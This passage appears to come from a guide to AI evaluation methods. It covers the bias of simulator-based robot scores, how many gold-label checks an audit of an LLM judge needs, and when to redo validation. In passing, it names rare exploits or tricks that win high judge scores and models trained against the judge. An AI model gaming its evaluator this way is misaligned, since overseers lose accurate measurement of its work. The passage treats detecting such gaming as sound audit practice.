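The savings are smaller than the formula predicts partly because the researchers used conservative intervals that are valid even for small samples. In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded, with an average real score of 0.983, and the simulator couldn't predict its rare failures. Subtracting simulated scores from real ones doubled the variance.

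The extra simulations are also a problem because they used different objects from the real trials. With four positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the real trials' objects and 0.772 on the others. If the other objects are simply harder, the correction can't remove that difference, and the estimate of real performance will be almost five points too low. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

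### How many gold checks an audit needs

A proxy that passed validation can become less accurate later, so a team should keep sending random items to the gold standard. Let D be the proxy score minus the gold score on one item. The average of D is the judge bias. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size Δ in that bias, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / Δ²

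For a pass/fail judge that disagrees with experts on 10% of answers, with errors in both directions equally common, Var(D) is 0.1.

| Change in judge bias | New checks, old bias known exactly | New checks, old bias from an equally large sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 79 | 157 |
| 5 points | 314 | 628 |
| 3 points | 873 | 1,745 |
| 2 points | 1,963 | 3,925 |

A team that can run 50 checks a week will detect a ten-point change within a few weeks but would need most of a year to detect a two-point change. If it runs a separate test every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat a surprising result on fresh items before changing anything.

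The audit should also count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately, because opposite errors can cancel in the average. Random checks are a poor way to find rare exploits. If a trick appears in one answer in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Adding a sample of the highest-scoring answers would find such tricks sooner, but the team should keep those checks out of the average or weight them to account for their chance of selection.

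Some changes call for fresh validation without waiting for an audit:

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge, or new judge prompt | Run it on the answers that already have gold labels |
| New model to evaluate | Get gold labels for a random sample of its answers |
| Different mix of questions | Get gold labels for a random sample of the new mix |
| New raters or marking guidelines | Have the new raters mark some of the old answers again |
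| Model trained or selected with the judge | Get gold labels for answers produced after the training or selection |

The first of these costs little, because the existing human labels remain valid when only the judge changes. A new model requires new labels, and Fiedler's biology results show the risk of trying to save on them.
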